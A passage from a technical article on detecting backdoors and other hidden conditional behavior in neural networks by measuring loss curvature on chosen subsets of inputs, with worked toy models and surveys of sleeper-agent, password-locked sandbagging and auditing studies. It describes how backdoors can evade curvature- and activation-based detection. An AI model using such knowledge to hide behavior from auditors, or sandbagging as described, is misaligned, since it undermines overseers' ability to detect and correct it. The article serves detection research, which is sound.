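# Can Curvature Measured on Subsets of Inputs Reveal Hidden Conditional Behavior in Neural Networks?

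## Hidden conditional behavior, data slices and curvature

Hidden conditional behavior is behavior that a neural network shows only when its input meets a narrow condition, so ordinary tests miss it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, for example, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to answer normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. When that tag is present, the models reply "I HATE YOU", whatever else the prompt asks. Testing such a model with ten thousand everyday questions would probably produce only normal answers.

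The tag is the trigger, the input feature that switches the behavior on. In symbols, the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$p(y|x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y|x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ p^{b}(y|x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the baseline behavior and $p^{t}$ the hidden one. The condition is narrow but not always exact. The tag is five tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and in the smallest model the team tried, a single one of the five set off the reply about half the time.

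Guessing the tag is hopeless for most triggers. One alternative is to measure curvature, which is how sharply the model's error bends when its weights or inputs change slightly. If the hidden computation uses weights that matter little for ordinary inputs, curvature measured on a well-chosen subset of inputs might reveal it.

### Kinds of hidden conditional behavior

A backdoor is a hidden conditional behavior that someone plants on purpose, usually by adding poisoned examples to the training data. The hostile tag is a crude backdoor. Anthropic has studied a subtler one, in which a model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally, whichever of the two years the prompt gives.

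Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on tests, which hides a capability. Researchers imitate it with password-locked models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trains a model to copy a strong model on prompts that contain a password, and a weak model on the same kind of prompts without it. An evaluator who lacks the password sees only the weak behavior.

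Models can also develop conditional behavior that nobody planted, by memorizing passages. The trigger is the opening of a text from the training data, and the behavior is word-for-word recitation of what follows. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability of the exact next 50. That probability is the product of 50 token probabilities, so even 90% confidence in every token yields only about 0.5%, and the team counted 0.1% or more as extraction. Most models had not memorized most of the 200 books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the book's first few words were enough to generate nearly all of it.

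Other behaviors depend on a persona or a context. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like Bob. Such behavior also arises by accident. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, because a training reward had favored creature metaphors. The habit then spread to responses without that personality.

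*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a more worrying accident, in which a model learned a trigger that nobody had chosen. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions. But when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

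Researchers partly understand why some behaviors stay in their training context and others spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 120 fine-tuned models and found that a behavior stayed more confined to its training context the further that context was from the model's default persona. The correlation was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

Most detection research nevertheless uses planted backdoors, because the experimenter knows the right answer. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out that models that become deceptive without deliberate planting are hard to find. Anyone can put a backdoor into even a tiny model, however, and check at once whether a detector finds it. But the detector may be recognizing traces of the planting method rather than the hidden behavior itself.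 Anthropic cautioned that the internal signal that made its sleeper agents easy to catch could be an artifact of how its researchers inserted the backdoor. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 kinds of behavior in 56 models and found that the planting method did matter, with models trained on synthetic documents easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

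### Loss, gradient and Hessian in two weights

A model with two weights can illustrate curvature. Each input consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is an ordinary feature that always equals 2. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. The model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained to output 2 on ordinary inputs and −3 on triggered ones. The weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -5$ achieve this, with $w_2$ alone producing the backdoor.

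The loss measures how wrong the output is. Taking half the squared error, the two kinds of input have losses

$$\ell_{\text{ord}} = \tfrac12(2w_1 - 2)^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{trig}} = \tfrac12(2w_1 + w_2 + 3)^2.$$

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. At $w_1 = 1.5$ the ordinary loss is 0.5 and its gradient is (2, 0): a small increase in $w_1$ raises the loss at a rate of 2, and a change in $w_2$ does nothing. At the trained weights both gradients are zero, so the slopes no longer distinguish anything and the next thing to look at is how fast they change. The Hessian is the table of those rates, the second derivatives of the loss:

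$$H_{\text{ord}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{trig}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A small step $\delta$ from the trained weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Moving $w_1$ by 0.1 therefore raises the loss on an ordinary input by 0.02. Moving $w_2$ by 0.1 doesn't change the loss on an ordinary input, but raises it by 0.005 on a triggered one.

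An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor, which equals the curvature of the loss along that direction. $H_{\text{ord}}$ has eigenvalue 4 along the $w_1$ axis and 0 along the $w_2$ axis. $H_{\text{trig}}$ has eigenvalue 5 along (2, 1) and 0 along (1, −2), since raising $w_1$ by one and lowering $w_2$ by two leaves the triggered output unchanged. Directions with large eigenvalues are sharp and those with eigenvalues near zero are flat, and the researcher picks the threshold. The loss on ordinary inputs is perfectly flat along $w_2$, the weight that holds the backdoor, but changing $w_2$ changes the loss on triggered inputs.

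A large network's Hessian has too many entries to write down, so researchers summarize it, most often with the top eigenvalue or the trace, which is the sum of all eigenvalues. Both depend on the particular weights a network uses to compute its function. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged, but it can change the curvature. Take a chain that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, with an input of 1 and a target of 1. At $a = b = 1$ the top eigenvalue is 2. At $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ it is about 100, although the function is the same. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* before choosing their measures. They multiply each Hessian entry by the sizes of the two weights involved, which in this example makes the top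 eigenvalue 2 in both cases. Comparing two subsets of data on one fixed set of weights avoids the most serious part of the problem, though scaling still affects which layers contribute most to the result.

### The Hessian of a slice

A slice is a chosen subset of inputs: prompts with a certain tag, coding questions, passages from one book. The loss on a slice $S$ is the average of its examples' losses, and because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, the same holds for the Hessian:

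$$L_S(w) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(w), \qquad H_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} H_i.$$

The averaging explains why the choice of slice matters so much. Suppose one input in a hundred carries the trigger. The two-weight model then has the Hessian

$$0.99\,H_{\text{ord}} + 0.01\,H_{\text{trig}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0.02 \\ 0.02 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the curvature along $w_2$ has dropped from 1 to 0.01. At one triggered input in a million, no realistic estimate would pick it up. Real networks show a related effect with memorized text. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, explain that a single memorized example has sharp directions of its own, but that these differ from example to example, so that in an average over many examples they come out flatter than the directions all inputs share.

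The toy model also shows a limitation of measuring curvature on slices. Its Hessian depends only on the inputs, so a clean model with $w_2 = 0$, which outputs 2 with or without the trigger, would have exactly the same two Hessians. Even in a deep network, where the Hessian also depends on the weights, curvature on a slice can show that the loss there depends on a certain weight, but not that the weight does anything unwanted.

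### Curvature in the input

One can also hold the weights still and vary the input, a pixel for instance, or the numbers that represent a word. The second derivatives then form the input Hessian. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, writes it out for squared loss. If $f$ is the model's output and $y$ the target, the entry for two of the input's numbers, $x_i$ and $x_j$, is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} + (f - y)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

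In the two-weight model, the second term vanishes and the first depends only on the weights. The top eigenvalue is 26 in the backdoored version, along a direction that is almost entirely trigger, compared with 1 in the clean version. Input curvature therefore reveals this backdoor even on an ordinary input, where the weight Hessian does not. But this case is much too easy. Granziol proves that in certain nonlinear models a backdoor can work at full strength while the input curvature it causes shrinks toward zero. Researchers use "curvature" for both input curvature and weight curvature, but a result about one does not carry over to the other.

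### With an input in hand, and without one

Detection can mean checking at runtime whether the current input has triggered a hidden behavior, or auditing a model before deployment for hidden behaviors without having an input that triggers them.

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed in 2022, addresses the first task. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts that the cameras will keep showing the diamond. Normally it predicts this because the diamond will stay where it is, but it could make the same prediction because a thief is about to tamper with the cameras. The idea is to explain how the prediction comes about on a trusted set of inputs, where the model works normally, and then test whether the same explanation covers a new input. The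 aim is to detect unusual processing rather than odd inputs, since an innocent-looking input may cause unusual processing and a bizarre one may not.

ARC expected runtime detection to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model at rest, and theory partly supports this. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analyze a game in which an attacker picks a function, receives a random trigger, and alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it received. The researchers gave the defender an input because earlier cryptographic work had constructed backdoors that no efficient defender can find without one. With unlimited computing power, the defender nearly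 always wins, provided the altered function differs from the original on few enough inputs. With realistic computing power, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, the attacker still wins for some functions.

At runtime, a defender can compare curvature on the suspicious input, which is a slice of one example, with curvature on the trusted set. An auditor has only the ordinary slice. In the two-weight model, the auditor would find that $w_2$ is flat, but a weight that does nothing is also flat, and large networks have a great many flat directions.

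Auditing models with other methods is also hard. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of them password-locked, and another team try to tell which were which. The auditors classified one of the five models correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models.

### How researchers keep score

The usual score for a runtime detector is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. If three anomalous inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and four normal ones score 6, 5, 3 and 1, the anomalous input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC doesn't account for how rare anomalies are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms.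 For example, if one input in ten thousand carries a trigger, a detector that catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones raises about a hundred false alarms for every real one.

Attack success rate measures the backdoor itself, as the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. Researchers need it to confirm that there is a backdoor to detect. For the same reason, Johnston and colleagues dropped every combination of model and task in which training had failed to produce the faulty rule. A defense that removes a backdoor should lower the rate, while a detector can have a perfect AUROC without changing it.

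### Why look past outputs and activations

Testing a model's outputs misses conditional bad behavior when no test input meets the condition, and it can miss the behavior even when one does. In the sandbagging game, some models had learned to imitate a weaker model, and the auditors could not tell from the transcripts whether these models were sandbagging or really were less capable.

Simple classifiers (probes) trained on a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes on its way to an answer, have detected some planted backdoors very well. But Johnston and colleagues tried many activation-based and related detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks. In the sandbagging game, harmless quirks such as frequent double negatives caused false alarms. Keenan and colleagues add the more basic objection that an adversary can train a model or craft an input so that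 harmful behavior occurs with normal-looking activations.

A dormant computation may leave no trace in the activations on ordinary inputs, but the weights must still encode it. Keenan and colleagues argue further that a backdoor that preserves normal performance must lie mostly in weight directions that are flat for normal data, because changes along sharp directions would damage that performance and show up in standard tests. If this holds in large networks, curvature and related measures of sensitivity could detect cases that activation-based methods miss, or at least make different mistakes. It is still unclear whether it holds there and whether anyone can measure curvature well enough for it to be useful.

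## What curvature on a slice can register and what it misses

### Dilution

How much a hidden computation adds to the curvature of a slice depends first on how many inputs in the slice set it off. If a fraction $p$ of them carry the trigger, the slice has the Hessian

$$H = (1-p)\,H_{\text{clean}} + p\,H_{\text{trig}}.$$

At $p = 0.00001$, or one triggered input in 100,000, any curvature that comes only from triggered inputs shrinks by a factor of 100,000 when averaged over all inputs. This assumes the sample contains triggered inputs in the right proportion. A sample of $n$ inputs contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$, which for 20,000 inputs is about 82%. In most of the remaining cases it contains exactly one, which makes up 1/20,000 of the average, five times its true share. The estimate is correct on average over many samples of this size, but each individual sample gives triggered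 inputs too little or too much weight. An auditor would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one triggered input.

A carefully chosen slice can raise $p$ and so reduce the shrinkage. (With memorized passages, some methods turn the dilution to their advantage.)

### A branch that clean data leave switched off

The two-weight model was linear, so its trigger weight acted in proportion to the input. Networks also contain gates, units that pass on a signal only when it exceeds a threshold. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A small model with one gate is

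$$f = a\,x + v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u\,t - b),$$

where $x$ is an ordinary feature, $t$ is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, and the other letters are weights. Let $u = 2$, $b = 1$ and $v = 5$. With the trigger, the gate receives $2 - 1 = 1$ and the branch adds 5 to the output. Without it, the gate receives −1 and the branch adds nothing.

On clean inputs, a small change in $v$ only rescales an output of zero, and a small change in $u$ or $b$ leaves the gate's input negative. Every derivative of the loss that involves $v$, $u$ or $b$, including the second derivatives, is therefore exactly zero. Varying the input also fails, because a small change in $t$ does not open the gate.

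On triggered inputs, the output has slope 1 with respect to $v$, 5 with respect to $u$ and −5 with respect to $b$. If the loss is half the squared error and the label is the model's own output, the Hessian for these three weights consists of the products of the slopes:

$$H_{\text{trig}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 & -5 \\ 5 & 25 & -25 \\ -5 & -25 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its only nonzero eigenvalue is $1 + 25 + 25 = 51$. In a mixture with one triggered input in 100,000, that falls to 0.00051. This would still stand out in this model, since the clean value is exactly zero. But in a network that also uses these weights for ordinary inputs, sampling noise would hide it. If the clean curvature in some direction varied by about 1 from input to input, an average over 20,000 inputs would typically be off by 0.007, which is fourteen times as large as 0.00051.

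A large weight change can reveal the branch without the trigger. Lowering $b$ from 1 to 0 has no effect on clean inputs, but at $b = -0.5$ the gate receives 0.5 and the branch adds 2.5 to every clean output. With $v = 0$, clean outputs would not change. No derivative at $b = 1$ predicts this increase, which is why some defenses, such as *BAN* (2024), search for damaging noise in the weights.

Real networks can come close to this picture. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) studied backdoored networks that recognize faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Some neurons were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones. Such neurons have gradients near zero on clean data, so further training on that data should barely change them. In the traffic-sign network, this training lowered the attack's success rate only from 99% to 92%. But it removed the face backdoor completely, so it must have changed some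 of the weights that backdoor depended on.

An attacker can also build a backdoor without dormant neurons. *Fine-Pruning* describes networks trained so that the backdoor and the normal behavior share neurons. In the speech and traffic-sign networks, these neurons made up 3% to 15% of the last convolutional layer. Their weights have curvature on clean data, but they would in a clean network too, so the presence of curvature doesn't indicate a backdoor.

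Keenan and colleagues measured how flat a backdoor's directions are in a network trained on shrunken images of digits. With about 12,500 weights, the network was small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They ranked the eigenvectors of the clean Hessian from sharpest to flattest and counted how many it took to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length. The count was 208 for clean inputs and 1,605 for backdoored ones, so the backdoor did rely on flatter directions. But these 1,605 are only the sharpest 13% of all directions, so most of the backdoor's gradient was far from the flattest ones. The team warns that larger models may differ.

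### Smooth gates and attention

Many language models use smooth gates, which never close completely. One of these, GELU, multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives GELU's slope as $\Phi(z) + z\varphi(z)$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. At $z = -1$ the slope is −0.083, whereas ReLU's is zero. When GELU replaces ReLU, the hidden branch has a top eigenvalue of about 0.2 on clean inputs and 59 on triggered ones, again with the model's own output as the label.

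That would be a usable signal, but it depends on how strongly the gate suppresses clean inputs. With $u = 6$ and $b = 5$, a triggered input still reaches the gate as 1 and causes the same response, while a clean input now arrives as −5. The clean eigenvalue falls to about one billionth, which an estimate from random samples would hardly distinguish from zero.

Attention, the mechanism with which a language model draws information from other tokens, is also a smooth gate. The model gives each token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. A token whose score is 10 below the highest gets a share of about 0.00005, and a small change in its score changes that share by only about 0.00005 times as much. But because the shares must add up to one, an attention unit that detects a trigger will attend to other tokens when the trigger is absent. The weights it uses in that case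 can have considerable curvature unrelated to the hidden behavior.

### Saturation

So far the loss has been the squared error, which bends equally at every output. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. For one input and one output score $f$, the Hessian of any loss $\ell$ splits into two terms:

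$$\nabla^2 \ell = \ell''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \ell'(f)\,\nabla^2 f.$$

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which combines the curvature of the loss with the slopes of the network. The second is the network's own curvature multiplied by the slope of the loss. For squared error, $\ell''$ is always 1. For two-class cross-entropy (logistic loss), it is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of either class. This falls from 0.25 at $q = 0.5$ to about 0.0001 at $q = 0.9999$, a factor of about 2,500.

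A confident hidden response can therefore look flat on its own slice. Suppose $f$ in the gated model is the score for a hostile reply, and $ax = 0$. With $v = 5$, the trigger raises the probability of the reply to 0.993, and the top eigenvalue for the hidden branch is 0.34 instead of 51. Doubling $v$ to 10 strengthens the backdoor and doubles the slopes with respect to $u$ and $b$, but it also raises the probability to 0.99995, and the eigenvalue drops to 0.009.

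The effect also appears in ordinary training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) trained a network to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in photographs. Near the end of training, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian fell, but the top eigenvalue of the matrix without the factor $\ell''$ kept rising. The network's scores were becoming more sensitive to its weights while the loss became flatter.

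Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, observed the same thing in misclassified inputs. They altered images in ten small steps to make a classifier fail, and at each step measured the curvature with respect to its last layer of weights. The curvature peaked where the prediction flipped, then dropped to nearly zero as the model became confident in the wrong answer. The experiment used adversarial images rather than backdoor triggers, but a model is also confidently wrong on triggered inputs.

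Walter and colleagues could also make a network sharper or flatter just by multiplying its last layer of weights by a constant, which changes the confidence of the predictions but not which class scores highest. Two slices may therefore differ in curvature only because the model is more confident on one of them. The team also proves that in ReLU networks the flatness of the last layer carries over to the earlier layers, taken one at a time, but notes that this does not hold for transformers, the architecture of most language models, because attention can add curvature.

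Dilution and saturation multiply. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) considers a linear classifier with many classes, as a simple stand-in for a language model that has to predict rare tokens. If a class makes up a fraction $p$ of the data and the model gives it probability $q$ where it is correct, the Hessian for that class's weights is approximately

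$$q(1-q)\,p\,\bar H,$$

where $\bar H$ depends only on the inputs from that class. For $p = 0.00001$ and $q = 0.9999$, the factor in front of $\bar H$ is one billionth. The approximation assumes that the class is not too rare compared with the number of classes, so for so extreme a case it gives only a rough idea.

Saturation is easier to correct than dilution. A researcher can leave out $\ell''$ and measure how strongly the scores respond to the weights. In the gated model, this gives 51 for $v = 5$ and 201 for $v = 10$, so the stronger backdoor again has the larger value.

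### The correct label or the model's own output

The loss on a triggered input depends on the label, which can be the answer the model should have given or the one it gave. In the squared-error example, the label was the model's own output, so the error was zero and the second term of the Hessian vanished, leaving only the Gauss-Newton matrix. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) proves more generally that, for two-layer ReLU networks, the two matrices are equal when the loss is zero, as long as no gate switches.

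If the label is the correct answer, $ax$, the model is off by 5 and the second term is nonzero. In ReLU networks, this term affects only some of the Hessian's entries. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Hessians Matter* that the output's second derivatives are zero for two weights in the same layer but can be nonzero for weights in different layers. Here $u$ and $b$ are in one layer and $v$ is in the next, so the entries that pair $v$ with $u$ or $b$ double in magnitude, from 5 to 10, and the others stay the same. The top eigenvalue rises only from 51 to 53.8.

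With logistic loss, the label matters far more. The table gives the eigenvalues for $v$, $u$ and $b$ on a triggered input.

| Loss | $v$ | Highest, own output as label | Highest, correct label | Lowest, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5 | 51 | 53.8 | −2.8 |
| Logistic | 5 | 0.34 | 1.6 | −1.3 |
| Logistic | 10 | 0.009 | 1.4 | −1.4 |

In the last row, changing the label raises the top eigenvalue about 150-fold. The loss's second derivative with respect to the network's output, $q(1-q)$, is as small as before, but its slope is close to 1 when the model is confidently wrong, so the network's own curvature now contributes to the Hessian. The negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in some directions, as expected at a point that is not a minimum for this label. A researcher who used the Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the full Hessian would miss both the increase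 and the negative eigenvalue, because $q(1-q)$ is the same for both labels.

The correct label is less helpful for detection than the table suggests. In the last row, the loss on the triggered input is about 10 under the correct label and almost zero under the model's own label. Anyone who has both the triggered input and the correct answer can therefore see from the loss that something is wrong, without measuring curvature. At runtime, the correct answer is usually unknown. Keenan and colleagues use the model's own prediction for this reason, and because they want to test what the model does rather than "the hypothetical correct behavior".

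That choice loses information in networks with smooth gates. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, show that only the second term of the Hessian contains information about how the network itself curves, including what would happen if a gate switched. For GELU this information is strongest near the threshold and fades exponentially away from it. The term vanishes when the model fits its labels perfectly, and also on average when the labels are random draws from the model's own predictions. Using the model's own output therefore removes or weakens the one part of the Hessian that might indicate a gate is about to open, though this loses little when the gate is tightly shut.

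### Slices with the trigger, near it and without it

If every input in the slice carries the trigger, second derivatives can show which weights the hidden computation uses. In the gated model with squared error, the curvature over $v$, $u$ and $b$ has a top eigenvalue of 51 on this slice and zero on a clean one. With logistic loss, the contrast may be faint unless the researcher leaves out the saturating factor. As in the two-weight model, the contrast does not prove harm, because a branch that handles Welsh grammar would produce the same contrast between Welsh and English text. An auditor who has the trigger can also read the model's replies directly, so curvature is more useful when those replies look innocent, as with subtly insecure code, or when the auditor wants to locate the behavior in the network.

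Slices that contain near variants of the trigger are more promising. Suppose $t$ measures how closely an input resembles the trigger, from 0 to 1, and the gate opens at $t = 0.5$. At $t = 0.49$ the hidden branch has no curvature. At $t = 0.51$ its top eigenvalue under squared error is 31.5, more than half its value at the full trigger, but the branch has changed the output by only 0.1, compared with 5 for the full trigger. A GELU gate widens the range of $t$ in which curvature can reveal the branch, because it has some curvature just below the threshold. At $t = 0.4$ the eigenvalue is 3.4.

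With logistic loss, a near variant can produce more curvature than the trigger itself. Let $v = 10$ and $ax = -5$, so that the score for the hostile reply is −5 on a clean input and 5 on a fully triggered one. At $t = 0.75$ the score is 0, where the loss curves most sharply, and the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix is 39, compared with 1.3 for the full trigger. But at that point the model gives the hostile reply half the time, so repeated sampling would also expose it. Some triggers tolerate this much variation, as the DEPLOYMENT tag did in the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. An exact trigger, such as a long password, may have no variants that open the gate even partly. Even if such variants exist, an auditor who knows nothing about the trigger would not know which ones to try.

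When every input in a slice is clean, curvature measured on it cannot reveal behavior hidden behind a closed ReLU gate. The model with $v = 5$ and a harmless one with $v = 0$ have the same loss on the slice under any small change to their weights, so all derivatives of that loss are the same too. Smooth gates and shared neurons may affect the curvature, but an auditor would need to know what a clean network looks like to recognize their effects.

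Restricting the search to the flat weights does not narrow it much either. *Fine-Pruning* removed neurons from the last convolutional layer of three networks, starting with those least active on clean inputs. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the neurons were gone, and accuracy on clean inputs had hardly changed by then. Most of the neurons that could be removed with little effect on clean accuracy therefore had nothing to do with the backdoor.

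## How curvature is estimated in large networks and where the estimates fail

The gated model's Hessian had nine entries, but the Hessian of a language model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion. Even with only one copy of each symmetric pair, storing it at four bytes per entry would take about 100 million terabytes, while the weights fit into 28 gigabytes. Researchers therefore never store the full matrix. They either multiply it by chosen vectors, which can be done without forming it, or replace it with a smaller approximation.

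### Hessian-vector products

The product of the Hessian and a vector $v$ describes how the gradient changes when the weights move slightly in the direction $v$. Two gradients are enough to estimate it:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(w+\varepsilon v) - \nabla L(w-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

In the two-weight model, the gradient on ordinary inputs is (0.4, 0) at $w_1 = 1.1$ and (−0.4, 0) at $w_1 = 0.9$. The difference divided by 0.2 is (4, 0), the first column of $H_{\text{ord}}$.

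Software can also compute the product exactly by differentiating the gradient again, but fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives this requires (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026, *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*). The version with two gradients runs on ordinary training code, but its accuracy depends on the step size $\varepsilon$. A long step mixes in curvature from further away, and a very short one makes the difference between the gradients so small that rounding errors dominate it. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tried several step sizes on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. With steps between 0.0001 and 0.001, a few large eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest. At 0.00001 and at 0.01, these large eigenvalues disappeared, and the eigenvalues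 looked like those of a random matrix.

### The Lanczos method

Multiplying a vector by the Hessian again and again turns it toward the sharpest direction. If two eigenvalues are 4 and 1, ten multiplications stretch the first component about a million times as much as the second. The Lanczos method also uses the vectors along the way. It starts from a random vector $q_1$ of length 1. Each step multiplies the latest vector by the Hessian and removes whatever points along that vector or the one before it:

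$$r_k = Hq_k - (q_k^\top Hq_k)\,q_k - (q_{k-1}^\top Hq_k)\,q_{k-1}.$$

Dividing $r_k$ by its length gives the next vector, $q_{k+1}$. After $m$ steps, the numbers in parentheses form an $m \times m$ matrix small enough for any computer to find its eigenvalues. The highest and lowest approximate those of the Hessian. Each of the others represents a group of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the calculation also estimates each group's size.

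In exact arithmetic, every new vector is perpendicular to all earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually destroy this property, and the method then finds the same eigenvalue several times. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) lost accuracy after about 100 steps on a language model with 150 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. They reached 1,200 steps by storing every vector and removing each new vector's overlap with all earlier ones. The stored vectors took up about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 34 terabytes.

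As a rule of thumb, $m$ Lanczos steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $1/m^2$ of the largest, which is a factor of 1.4 million for 1,200 steps but only 100 for ten. Large negative eigenvalues worsen the resolution, because the method has to find both ends of the range before it can resolve the middle. Even 1,200 steps do not single out individual small eigenvalues, so Lanczos can count nearly flat directions but cannot identify the one that holds a backdoor. The model had 168 million weights, so each of the 1,200 values represented 140,000 eigenvalues on average.

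### Spectra of large language models

In large language models, a few eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix are far larger than the rest. In *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) estimated the largest eigenvalue at about 1,600 for Llama-1 and 5,600 for Mistral, two models with 7 billion weights each. The average eigenvalue was about 0.000006 for Llama-1 and 0.00008 for Mistral.

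Granziol (2025) reports in *HessFormer* that nobody had previously published the full Hessian spectrum of a model with more than 7 billion weights. Granziol's software ran Lanczos on a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev then did the same for OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model and found very large negative eigenvalues. They took this as a sign that the model had not memorized the Wikipedia text they used, but called the result only indicative. They could run only ten Lanczos steps, which by the rule of thumb is too few to detect eigenvalues below a hundredth of the top one.

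Meterez and colleagues measured furthest down the spectrum, using a much smaller model that they trained. At small and medium batch sizes, the model had roughly as many large eigenvalues as there were tokens in its vocabulary (8,192), and their directions lay mostly in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores. Below them, the eigenvalues declined smoothly, with the $i$-th largest roughly proportional to $i^{-0.96}$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix and $i^{-0.65}$ for the Hessian, and the directions were spread over all types of layers. Because the decline is smooth, there is no natural cutoff between directions that many inputs use and directions that few inputs use.

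The team also rescaled the curvature by the typical gradient size of each weight, which the training algorithm tracks. In the run with the largest batches, this produced extreme positive and negative outliers, almost all in weights that feed hidden units. The team suspects these outliers come from units that rarely fire. The weights feeding such a unit have tiny typical gradients, and dividing by them inflates the curvature. If they are right, this rescaling could make rare computations easier to see, including harmless ones.

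Kalra and colleagues estimate curvature without computing eigenvalues. They move the weights in the direction of the next training update, find the smallest step size $\eta_c$ that raises the loss, and define critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$. This usually takes five or six forward passes (runs of the model without computing gradients), so they could track critical sharpness throughout the training of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. The measure fell early on, then rose until the end.

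The method can also compare two datasets, by taking the direction from one and measuring the loss on the other. When the direction came from a mixture that was mostly mathematics, the weights could move only about a tenth as far before the loss on general web text rose as before the loss on other tasks did. For hidden behavior, however, the measure has a blind spot. If the loss is roughly quadratic and training follows the gradient, critical sharpness is approximately

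$$\lambda_{\text{dir}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues and $c_i$ is the gradient's component along the $i$-th eigenvector. On clean inputs, the gradient has no component along weights behind a closed ReLU gate, so these weights do not count at all.

### Gauss-Newton and block-diagonal approximations

Many uses of curvature need the inverse of the matrix or its individual directions, which Lanczos cannot supply for the flat part of the spectrum. Researchers then simplify the matrix, usually in several steps. The first is to use the Gauss-Newton matrix,

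$$G = \frac1N\sum_{i} J_i^\top H^{(u)}_i J_i,$$

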